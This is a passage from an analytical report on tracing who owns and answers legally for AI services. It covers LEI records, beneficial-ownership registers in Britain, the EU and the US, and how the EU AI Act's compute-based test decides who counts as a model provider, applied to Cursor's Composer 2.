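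No financial rule requires a company to have an LEI just because it runs an AI service, rents servers or takes card payments. Clothoff's company in the British Virgin Islands, for instance, would not need one to sell fake nudes by subscription. The companies that are hardest to identify are therefore among the least likely to be in the LEI database.

### Technology suppliers under the EU's DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to their supervisors on request. The register identifies each supplier by a code and records the supplier's ultimate parent. For services that support a critical or important function, it must also include the subcontractors on which the service depends, numbered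 by their place in the supply chain.

If a bank relies on an AI system to approve payments and treats it as critical, the register might list the application company first, the cloud host second and the model's developer third. Regulators have few other records in which a company must list the chain of suppliers behind a service.

The EU's financial supervisors wanted suppliers to use the LEI, but in 2024 the European Commission insisted that EU suppliers should have a choice between the LEI and the European Unique Identifier, which is based on a company's number in its national register. EU companies already have this number and don't pay an annual fee for it. As a result, the same supplier can appear under its LEI in one bank's register and under its European Unique Identifier in another's. A supervisor who wants to know how many banks depend on the supplier first has to match the two codes.

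According to GLEIF, DORA has led more companies to get LEIs. Another post, *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2025), credits DORA with growth throughout 2025, particularly in Latvia and Lithuania. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of codes rose by 5.2% in Latvia and 4.7% in Lithuania, compared with 3% worldwide. Latvia has only about 4,000 codes and Lithuania about 5,000, so these increases amount to a few hundred companies.

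DORA's registers go to supervisors, so a customer harmed by a bank's chatbot could not use them to look up the chain of suppliers. The registers may also be incomplete, because a bank can list only the subcontractors that its suppliers disclose.

### How many records name a parent

The network scientist Peixoto extracted every parent relationship from the LEI database as of October 1, 2026, and found 170,510 pairs of a company and its parent. Dividing this by the roughly 3.1 million active codes gives about 5.5%, but the true share of companies that name a parent is lower because a company with different direct and ultimate parents appears in two pairs. In August, GLEIF counted 141,155 records with a parent relationship, or about 4.5% of active codes.

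GLEIF also counted 3,210,747 records with "complete" parent information that month, about 94% of all records. RapidLEI, an issuer, reported 90% for October 2025 in its *LEI Statistics*. These figures are compatible with the 4.5% because a company can complete its record by giving a permitted reason for not naming a parent. The database has a code for each reason.

| Code in the record | What it means | Typical case |
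|---|---|---|
| NATURAL_PERSONS | People control the company, with no parent company that fits the definition | A founder owns all the shares |
| NON_CONSOLIDATING | A company controls it but does not have to prepare consolidated accounts | A small family holding company |
| NO_KNOWN_PERSON | Nobody is known to control it | A listed company with thousands of small shareholders |
| NO_LEI | It has a parent, but the parent has no LEI | A parent that no rule requires to get one |
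| NON_PUBLIC | It can't or won't publish the information | A law or contract forbids disclosure |

In June 2026, 4% of companies named a direct parent with an LEI, 4% said their parent didn't have one, 3% withheld the information, and 89% reported having no parent under the definition. Most of the 89% are probably reporting correctly, because most companies are small and owned by people. If the 3% that withheld the information have parents, about 11% of companies have one, and a little over a third of those name it. That is a fairer measure of the ownership data than 4.5%, but it is still a poor result for a database meant to show who owns whom.

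A reader of the database can't tell which of the 89% are wrong. An issuer can check a named parent against the parent's accounts, but it is much harder to confirm that a company has no parent. Some records that name a parent also contain obvious mistakes. Four companies are listed as their own parents, and a few records give an ownership share above 100%. Only 20,579 of the 170,510 company-parent pairs include an ownership share.

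A record passes GLEIF's policy conformity test if it is up to date and its parent information is complete. According to RapidLEI, 58% of records worldwide passed in October 2025. A record can pass without naming a parent, even if the reason it gives for the omission is wrong.

### What the records of AI developers show

OpenAI has several companies in the database, and the records of three of them give no parent.

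| Company | Parent in the LEI record | What another document shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ireland Limited | NO_KNOWN_PERSON, for both direct and ultimate parent | Its 2024 accounts name OpenAI Global, LLC as intermediate parent and OpenAI, Inc. as ultimate parent |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | None shown | – |
| OAI International, Inc. | NO_KNOWN_PERSON, for both direct and ultimate parent | – |

The clearest conflict is in the LEI record for OpenAI Ireland, which gives the reason NO_KNOWN_PERSON. That reason is meant for companies that nobody controls, but OpenAI's *Abridged Financial Statements* for OpenAI Ireland show a company with one euro of share capital that earns its revenue from its parent. OpenAI signed those accounts in July 2025, and the LEI record dates from March 2026. The group reorganised between those dates, which may have changed the names of the parents but is very unlikely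 to have left the Irish company without one. Most likely, someone chose the wrong reason on the form.

The record is still marked "fully corroborated" because that label covers the company's name, address and registration, but not its parents. An investigator who saw only the LEI record could conclude that the corporate chain ended in Dublin. That would matter to someone with a large claim, because the Irish company's net assets were only €441,963 at the end of 2024. Limited liability might protect the parent, but the claimant would at least need to know that it existed.

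*OPENAI OPCO, LLC*, a lookup site's copy of the second company's record, shows no parent and no reason for omitting one. The site may not copy such reasons, so an investigator should check the original record in GLEIF's database.

The third record, *OAI INTERNATIONAL, INC*, lists the company's other name as OpenAI, L.L.C., which appears in older versions of OpenAI's terms. A claimant with an old contract could therefore use the database to find the company's newer name and its Delaware registration number. The company's name ends in "Inc.", which normally means a corporation, but the record lists its legal form as a limited liability company. The record is also marked as fully corroborated.

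Names can also mislead. A search for Anthropic brings up *Anthropic AI Lab Ecosystem ETF*, an investment fund that shares an address with the fund manager Harbor Capital Advisors in Chicago. The developer of Claude is a different legal entity, Anthropic PBC, which does not appear in the same search, although it could be in the database under a name that the search missed. Its absence would not be suspicious, because a private company that doesn't trade securities may have no reason to get an LEI.

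Large listed companies usually have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Alphabet and Meta Platforms both do, but an investigator needs it less for them because American listed companies must publish lists of their significant subsidiaries. The LEI database could help most with private groups and small foreign operators, but these are also the companies most likely to be missing from it or to have no parent listed.

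For these companies, an LEI record is most useful for finding better sources. OpenAI Ireland's record gives its company number, 737350, and anyone can search the Irish company register for that number to get the accounts that name both parents.

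## Identifying the people who own a company: beneficial-ownership registers

An LEI record can link a company to its parent, but it never contains a person's name. Finding the beneficial owners, the people at the top of the ownership chain, requires a separate database called a beneficial-ownership register. By 2020, more than 80 countries and territories had approved laws requiring companies to report their owners to a government authority, according to Knobel and Seabarron (2020).

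The beneficial owner's name is most useful when the investigation leads only to a company with one director and no assets. The owner may have another company that holds the money, or may be behind several services that look unrelated. Because of limited liability, though, the name alone doesn't give a claimant somebody to sue.

Britain's register, which anyone can search for free, lists these owners as "people with significant control" (PSCs). An entry gives the person's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth, and a correspondence address. It also shows when the control began and ended, so an investigator can see who owned a company at the time of the harm. Shareholdings appear only as bands, such as more than 25% but not more than 50%.

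Companies declare their own beneficial owners to the register, so the register's value depends on how hard it is to make a false or empty declaration.

### What the international standard requires

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the world's standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 24, countries should ensure that their authorities can quickly find out who owns a company. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R24* (2022) acknowledges "widely publicised failures to prevent misuse of legal persons" under the previous version. The revised version requires countries to combine several sources of ownership information. Companies must hold accurate, up-to-date information about their owners, and a public authority must hold it too, in a register or through another arrangement that gives equally quick access. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial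 Ownership of Legal Persons* explains that countries that combined sources had done better in its evaluations.

Most definitions of a beneficial owner include a minimum shareholding, usually 25%. *FATF recommendation 24*, by Open Ownership, a non-profit that advises governments on these registers, explains that FATF used to give 25% as an example, which many countries read as a recommendation. The draft revisions made 25% the maximum, so a country may choose a lower threshold.

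FATF wrote Recommendation 24 for police, tax offices and other authorities, not for people harmed by an AI service. It does not require public access to ownership information.

### Britain published first and checked later

Britain launched the world's first fully open register of company owners in June 2016. *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a blog post by the British company registrar, Companies House, gives the register's test for who counts as a PSC. A PSC is anyone who holds over 25% of a company's shares or votes, can choose or dismiss its directors, or shapes its main decisions by other means. The last criterion can cover a founder who has sold most of the shares but still runs the business.

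For more than nine years, Companies House did not check that the people on the register were who they claimed to be. Identity checks became compulsory on November 18, 2025. Directors must now prove their identity before their company can be formed, and a new person with significant control (PSC) must do so within 14 days. Companies House phased in the checks for existing directors and owners over the following year.

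### The EU opened its registers and then closed them

A 2018 directive required every EU country to let any member of the public see who owned its companies. In two Luxembourg cases, a company named Sovim and a claimant the court called WM challenged this access. WM argued that publication put him and his family at risk. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement, ruling that opening the data to everyone seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection and went beyond what was strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days.

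The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, and the EU based its new access rules on that view. Member states had until July 2026 to write these rules into national law. People who qualify include journalists, researchers, civil-society groups and anyone about to do business with a company, as long as their purpose is connected with preventing money laundering or related crimes. A customer who got bad medical advice from a chatbot probably doesn't qualify, though a journalist investigating the chatbot's operator might.

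An EU regulation that applies from July 10, 2027 sets one definition of a beneficial owner for the whole EU and makes some non-EU companies register too, for example when they buy property in the EU or win a public contract. The accompanying directive requires the authorities that run the registers to check what companies submit and lets them inspect company premises.

### The United States exempted its own companies

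The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The database was for law enforcement and other authorised users, not the public. Reporting began in January 2024. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in an interim rule in March 2025, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026.

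Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report their owners to FinCEN, and they don't have to report American owners. An American who ran a nudification service through a company in Cyprus would not appear in the database, even if the company registered in Delaware. A foreign operator that only has a website would usually not need to register in any state, so it would not have to report its owners.

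FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information American owners had already reported. Twenty-one attorneys general sued on October 27, 2026 in the federal court in Eugene, Oregon, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026). According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9% of businesses are now exempt and the deletion is set for February 2027. The states argue that FinCEN exceeded its powers, skipped required steps and gave no advance warning of the deletion. If they win after February, the records may already have been deleted.

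The Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to hear two challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The Act is still law, so a later administration could bring domestic companies back into its reporting requirements by writing another rule.

### Whom a company has to name

Suppose that company Y runs a chatbot. Company X owns 60% of Y, and a woman, A, owns 40% of X. Many small investors hold the remaining shares in both companies. A's indirect share of Y is

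0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 24%

This is just under the usual 25%, but that doesn't settle whether Y has to name A, because the rules treat indirect ownership differently.

British law does not multiply ownership stakes along a chain of companies. It treats A as holding X's shares in Y only if A has a majority stake in X, and A has only 40%. If X is a British company, Y names X as its controller and X's own entry names A, who has more than 25% of X, so an investigator can find A in two searches. If X is an unlisted company in the British Virgin Islands, like the one behind Clothoff, Y normally can't name X because X doesn't publish its owners in a way that British law accepts. Y can then truthfully declare that it has no person with significant control (PSC), unless A influences Y enough to qualify in some other way.

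The EU regulation does multiply the stakes along a chain, and A's resulting 24% of Y is below its 25% threshold. But under a special rule for chains that combine ownership with control, anyone who holds at least 25% of a company that controls Y is also a beneficial owner of Y. A holds at least that much of X, and X controls Y because it holds more than half of Y's shares. Y will therefore have to name A from July 2027.

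Now suppose that five people each own 20% of Y directly, so none of them reaches 25%. In Britain, Y can declare that it has no PSC, unless the five have agreed to vote together, in which case each counts as holding the combined stake. Under the EU regulation, Y has to explain that it found no beneficial owner and name its senior managers instead, so the people listed in the register would be employees. The European Commission can lower the threshold to as little as 15% for types of company with a high risk of money laundering. At 15%, all five would count as beneficial owners.

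| Ownership of Y | UK | EU from July 2027 | New York's law for large AI developers, with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 40% of X, and X owns 60% of Y | Y doesn't name A; X does, if X is British | Y names A | Y names A, if the law counts indirect shares |
| Five people own 20% each | Nobody | Nobody as an owner; senior managers instead | All five |

Small differences in a threshold's wording can also change who it covers. If four people own exactly 25% each, Britain's threshold of "more than 25%" covers none of them, while the EU's "25% or more" covers all four. A 5% threshold could produce up to 20 names for one company, many of them investors who have never influenced a decision.

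The British register gives shareholdings in bands, so outsiders also can't calculate an indirect share exactly. If the register shows that A has between 25% and 50% of X, and that X has between 50% and 75% of Y, A's share of Y could be anything from 12.5% (0.25 × 0.50) to 37.5% (0.50 × 0.75).

Owners can avoid any threshold by using nominees, who hold shares in their own names for somebody else. British law requires the company to name the person behind the nominee. But LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* pointed out in 2023 that nominees and trustees did not have to tell Companies House whom they were acting for. A false entry that lists a nominee as the owner looks the same as a correct one.

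### What campaigners found in the British data

Because the British register is open, outsiders can test it. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, did this in 2018 with volunteers from DataKind UK. They combined the ownership entries from March 1 with lists of company officers and politicians and with other data, more than ten million records in all. They then searched for patterns that an honest company would be unlikely to produce.

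About 3.6 million companies, or 87% of those the rules covered, had complied by naming at least one owner, and the average company had only 1.13. The other results were less encouraging. *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (Tax Research UK, 2019) gives newer figures for three of the four patterns in the table.

| Pattern in the register | Companies in 2018 | Companies in 2019 | Possible innocent explanation |
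|---|---|---|---|
| The company declares that it has no beneficial owner | 335,010 | 336,224 | Nobody has more than 25% |
| The owner also controls over 100 other companies | Over 9,000 | 6,711 | An agent keeps ready-made companies for sale |
| The company names a foreign company that seems not to qualify | 10,150 | – | Somebody misread the rules |
| The companies appear to own each other in a circle | 328 | 487 | A filing mistake, since British law bans circular shareholding |

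In 2018, about 8% of companies claimed to have no beneficial owner. Many of these claims were surely true, but Companies House accepted them without evidence. At most addresses that hosted more than 100 companies, few companies made this claim, and the average was 3%. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies did. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 of them.

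Some false declarations are ordinary mistakes. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, and his wife owned a property company that declared on formation that it had no person with significant control (PSC), although each of them held more than 25%. Hunt's spokesman blamed an accountant. Other false declarations are harder to explain that way. The Ukrainian bank PrivatBank alleged in court that about $1.7 billion in fraudulent loans had gone to three British companies. All three declared in 2017 that they had no PSC. In early 2018 two of them named the same man as their PSC, with an address in the city where the bank has its headquarters.

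When a company declares no owner, the entries of the companies further down the chain may not lead an investigator to a person, even if those entries are correct. Global Witness found another 46,042 companies whose ultimate controller was a company that had declared no owner.

None of these patterns proves wrongdoing, and the analysis can't show how many of the 3.6 million companies with a named owner named the right one. An invented person with a plausible name, address and birth date would have passed every test. The group did find one owner whose date of birth was in the future, and Knobel and Seabarron note that it found 500 ways of writing "British" in the nationality field.

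### Foreign companies that own British property

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain created a second register, the Register of Overseas Entities. Foreign companies that own land in the UK must declare their beneficial owners in it, with some exceptions, such as companies that bought their land in England and Wales before 1999. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) tested the register a year after it opened. The researchers took the Land Registry's list of 152,000 properties in England and Wales owned by foreign companies and looked up each company's declaration.

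For 71% of the properties, the public still could not get essential information about who benefited from them. The government objected to this way of measuring, arguing that the register was only meant to reveal who owned the foreign company, and that details of trusts should go to officials, not the public. Even by that narrower standard, essential information was missing for 31% of the properties.

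The study traced the missing information to five gaps, which overlap because one company can have several problems.

| Gap | Share of foreign companies | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| The company seems to have broken the law by not registering | 12–17% | 9,000–13,000 |
| It registered but declared no owner | 10% | 11,000 |
| A trust is involved, so the public can't see who benefits | At least 27% | 69,000 |
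| A partnership is involved and may have undeclared partners | At least 2% | 2,400 |
| It named another company, whose owners should appear elsewhere | 34% | 69,000 |

The number of unregistered companies was hard to estimate because the Land Registry and Companies House lists had no identifier in common. Advani and colleagues matched them by company name, allowing for typing errors, and found no match for 5,500 property owners. Some of these had a valid reason not to be registered, as about 300 had bought before 1999 and up to 800 had already sold. To find out how often the matching had failed, the researchers searched by hand for 100 unmatched companies chosen at random and found 13. They concluded that the matching could have missed up to 1,100 companies. Subtracting all of these left about 3,400 companies that had broken the law. With the most pessimistic assumptions, the figure was 4,900.

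A shared company number in both lists would have made most of this work unnecessary. Parliament passed an act in October 2023 that requires foreign companies to report the title numbers of their properties, though the plan at the time was to keep those numbers off the public register.

More than four in five companies had registered, and most of the missing names had been left out legally. César Poux, one of the researchers, called the problems "self-inflicted" and blamed flawed legislation. In the study's hypothetical example, five oligarchs under sanctions each own 20% of a company with a portfolio of expensive London houses, and none of them would have to appear in the register. The researchers recommend lowering the ownership threshold for reporting to 5% and making owners report the exact size of their shares, so that readers could see how much of a company was unaccounted for.

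From the start, the register has required a British professional under regulatory supervision, such as a lawyer or accountant, to check a company's details before the company files them. But the professional didn't have to verify a declaration that a company had no owners. Advani and colleagues cite a legal review which concluded that the process was good at checking people's identities but poor at checking whether they were the owners.

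### A year of identity checks

The checks that began in November 2025 have the same limitation. They establish that a named person exists and is the person who registered, so a nominee with a genuine passport will pass.

After one year, around 90% of active companies had complied, and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Appointments are posts rather than people, since one person can be the director of several companies and the owner of others. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives more exact figures for November 11: 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, and another 11.4% were on a path towards compliance or enforcement.

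The checks led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data, equal to about 0.6% of the verified appointments. Companies House also found 14,000 wrong addresses for PSCs. The low correction rate could mean the old entries were mostly right, or that the checks missed other errors because they covered only names and birth dates. Neither the corrections nor the wrong addresses show how many companies have named their real owners. A better test would be to repeat the 2018 analysis and see whether fewer companies now declare that they have no owner.

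The penalties so far are small. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service, a government agency that prosecutes company offences, won its first convictions under the new rules. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that three directors were fined £80, £166 and £307 plus costs. One was about nine months late. Another had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague carry on as a director. All three had filed under their own names, so they were presumably easy to find. Fines of this size won't worry somebody hiding the ownership of a profitable service, although Companies House also reports cases that ended in disqualification. Companies House plans to mark the public entries of people who miss the deadline. This may be more effective, because a bank or cloud host could see the mark before accepting the company as a customer.

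### Privacy, paperwork and the replies

WM objected in the Luxembourg case that a public list of rich people is useful to criminals. Anyone can copy the data, and a company's owner can't know who has it or get it back. The objection applies even to owners of small firms, since a fraudster may be interested in their names, birth months and approximate shareholdings, though the police are not.

Supporters of open registers reply that people in danger can ask for protection. In 2018, out of several million owners, only 199 had secured the right to keep their details off the British register. Fewer than 30 cases had arisen in the overseas register by 2023. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because applicants have to show a serious risk of violence or intimidation. The figures leave out people who suffered fraud or harassment, or who didn't know they could apply.

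Supporters also argue that public access improves the data. After Britain removed the charge for company records in 2015, searches rose from about 6 million a year to over 2 billion. Journalists found the mistake about Jeremy Hunt's company, and campaigners found the circular ownership. Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* warns against using its findings to argue against public registers, since nobody could have made those findings with a closed register. Researchers can also search the data for unusual patterns, as Tax Justice Network's *Uncovering hidden power in the UK's PSC register* (2025) does for 5.2 million individual owners and 6.1 million entities. Open Ownership argues that police in other countries can use a public register without a formal request. By 2018, British police and those of Britain's overseas territories had used their private channel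 to exchange ownership information just over 70 times in about two years.

The EU's compromise excludes idle and malicious searchers and admits the people most likely to find errors, but it also prevents casual searches. A tenant, customer or small supplier rarely has an interest that an official would recognise as legitimate, and may not bother to apply. This is a serious loss when an AI service causes harm, because the person searching is usually a victim or a victim's lawyer, and a court order may be their only alternative.

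In the United States, where the database was never public, the main argument was about paperwork. *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called the rule "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners". Each form is short because most companies have one or two owners, but millions of people have to learn that it exists and remember to update it. British experience suggests that the task itself is manageable. In a Companies House survey, 86% of customers found the identity check straightforward, although the survey may have missed people who gave up on it.

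The stronger form of the burden argument is that criminals will lie on the form, so the burden of reporting falls on honest owners. The attorneys general answer that the records help investigators trace money and may include evidence of unsolved crimes. A false filing can also help investigators, because it is an offence that prosecutors may find easier to prove than the underlying crime.

### Why some registers produced usable names

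Researchers have examined the British registers most closely because they could download them. Outsiders can't measure whether the EU and American registers contained better or worse information. The comparison below therefore combines evidence about the British registers with the legal rules elsewhere.

| Register | Who checks the entries | Who can search | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK company owners, 2016–2025 | Nobody, as a rule | Everyone | Not covered |
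| UK company owners, since November 2025 | Companies House or an authorised agent, for identity only | Everyone | Not covered |
| UK Register of Overseas Entities | A regulated professional, mainly for identity | Everyone, except for most trust details | Covered if they own land |
| EU registers under the new rules | The authority that runs the register, with powers of inspection | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest | Covered in some cases, such as buying property |
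| US database, since August 2026 | FinCEN doesn't routinely check | Authorities and some banks | Covered if registered in a US state, but only for foreign owners |

The value of verification depends on which claims officials check. Officials checked identities for Britain's overseas register from the start, but 71% of properties still lacked full public information because the checks did not cover trusts, small shareholdings or claims that there was no owner. The EU's new registers are the only ones in the table where officials will have a clear duty to question the ownership claim, and nobody will know how well that works until some years after 2027.

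Penalties seem to work when they block something the owner wants. A foreign company that hasn't registered in Britain can't easily sell its property, because the Land Registry can refuse to record the sale. At least 83% of the companies had registered within a year. India's central bank got a similar result by requiring an LEI for large loans. Ordinary fines are weaker. Before 2025, Companies House also didn't question companies that declared they had no owner.

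Global Witness gives one piece of evidence that disclosure deters abuse. Scottish limited partnerships, which often featured in money-laundering scandals, had to declare their owners from June 2017. New registrations in the last quarter of 2017 were 80% below their peak at the end of 2015. But that peak came a year and a half before the rule, so other causes must explain part of the fall, and some of the business may have moved to other kinds of firm. In early 2018, 35% of the partnerships reported that they had not finished identifying their owners.

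Missing identifiers made these registers much less useful. The British data had no unique number for each person, only a name and a month of birth, so Global Witness often couldn't tell whether two entries with a common name referred to the same owner. Since 2025 everyone who passes the identity check has received a personal code, but the code isn't public. If a corporate owner's entry includes its company number and the register that issued it, an investigator can go straight to the next company in the chain.

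Foreign companies are the largest gap in these registers for anyone tracing an AI service. Open Ownership (2021) warned that registers of foreign companies are hard to run, mainly because the authorities struggle to verify owners whose records are in another country. Britain and the EU require foreign companies to register their owners only for specific activities, such as buying land or bidding for public work. Selling an AI service over the internet doesn't trigger either requirement, so the owner of an offshore chatbot company will usually appear only in the register of the country where the company was formed, if that country has one and lets the investigator see it.

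## Deciding which party carries the legal duty

An investigator who knows every company behind a service, and who owns them, still has to find out which of them owes a legal duty, because each law defines the responsible party differently. The EU has the fullest set of rules. Its AI Act gives providers and deployers duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and its product liability law sets out who must compensate an injured person. A company with no duties under the AI Act may still have to pay compensation under the liability law.

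The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Kimi, can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. An AI system is the finished software, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Most of a system provider's duties concern high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the main guide to who counts as a model's provider. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

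### Finding a model's provider

An investigator can use the guidelines as a procedure with five steps.

1. Check that the model is general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and that the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much computing power went into it.
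2. Check that somebody has placed it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. An API, a download, a chatbot or a phone app all count. So does purely internal use, if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.
3. Find out who developed the model, or had it developed, and placed it on the market under their own name.
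4. Find out whether anybody else has since modified it heavily enough to become a provider too.
5. Check whether the provider qualifies for the open-source exemptions.

The third step causes the most trouble when several companies are involved.

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Company A pays company B to develop a model, and A places it on the market | A |
| A developer uploads its model to another firm's repository, such as Hugging Face | The developer |
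| A consortium has a model built and places it on the market | Usually the consortium's coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer supplies a model in the EU to a firm that builds it into a product | The developer, while the firm may be the provider of the system |
| A developer supplies a model outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a product for the EU | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU, in which case the customer |

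When company A commissions a model from company B, the legal duty belongs to A, but a fingerprint or weight comparison might identify B, which trained the model. White-label resale can look the same from outside, but there the developer normally remains the provider, because the reseller bought access to an existing model and didn't have one developed. Outsiders usually can't see the contract that distinguishes the two cases.

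The rule on supply outside the EU also depends on a document. Suppose an American developer sells API access to an American app company, which then launches a tutoring app in Ireland. The model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the developer becomes its provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The app company then becomes the provider and has to document a model it didn't train and may not be able to inspect.

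An investigator therefore needs the developer's terms as they stood when the app launched. With an open-weight model, a republisher may have dropped the exclusion, because republishers often change the licence. The app company might then have become a provider without warning.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market there. This gives an investigator at least an address in Europe.

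### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

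Measuring a significant change directly would be hard, so the Commission uses compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, as an indicator. A modifier is a provider if

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original model > 1/3

The test is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given set of examples takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many weights.

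Developers often don't publish their compute figures. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the ratio. That threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

The fixed thresholds can give a very different result. Suppose a company spends 10²³ operations on fine-tuning a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ to train. If it knows the original figure, it has used 1/60 of the original compute and has no provider duties. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, it has used three times the fixed threshold and becomes a provider. Not knowing rarely helps the modifier, because the fixed thresholds assume that the original was about as small as a model in its class can be. Companies that modify models therefore have a reason to ask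 developers how much compute the original training used.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Its duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, so a heavily modified model can have two accountable entities, one for the base and one for the changes.

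Compute is a poor guide to some of the most important modifications. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, far below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative under the guidelines, so the European Commission could still decide that such a change significantly increased systemic risk. But a volunteer who uploads an altered copy will probably see the number and conclude that the duties don't apply. The Commission also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. So for most of the millions of derivatives on Hugging Face, nobody has a model provider's duties for the modifications.

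### Applying the test to Composer 2

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is a useful test case because the company disclosed the ratio. According to Lee Robinson's statement in Dataconomy, about a quarter of the compute came from the base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the rest from Cursor's own training, so

0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

which is nine times the threshold of 1/3. The calculation doesn't need the total amount of compute, only the shares. In general, a modifier passes the threshold whenever the base accounts for less than 75% of the total.

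Composer 2.5, which has the same base, goes further, with 85% of its compute budget used for Cursor's own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The ratio of that training to the rest of the compute is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the threshold.

On these figures, Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, is the provider of both models under the guidelines if it offers them in the EU. The best public evidence that Anysphere has a provider's duties is Robinson's statement defending Cursor against the charge that it had merely repackaged somebody else's model.

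It isn't clear which compute Robinson counted. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Part of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and its weights are then adjusted according to how well those answers scored. Generating the answers takes a lot of compute but doesn't change any weights, so Anysphere could argue for leaving it out. To get below the threshold, it would have to exclude more than eight ninths of its training compute.

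Measurement error is less of a problem. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%. If Anysphere's share were 30% too high and Moonshot's 30% too low, the ratio would still be about 1.6, almost five times the threshold.

Composer 2 might even have systemic risk when its base does not. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines add the compute behind those weights to the new model's total. Composer 2's total is four times the base's, so it would exceed 10²⁵ if the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, the model from which K2.5 was developed, gives 15.5 trillion tokens of training text, and about 32 billion of the model's weights are active for each token. With the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, this is

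6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

Kimi K2's first training run alone would therefore put Composer 2 over the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The estimate is rough because Robinson rounded his figure and may have measured the two shares differently. Anysphere could also argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but that would be hard to argue about a model built on Kimi K2.5, which is plainly general-purpose.

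The Commission has been able to act on this since August 2, 2026, when, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Composer 2 has no grace period. Only models from before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

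The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is not publicly known whether Anysphere received one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, but he was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of any action over Composer 2, so no known case has been decided under the one-third test.

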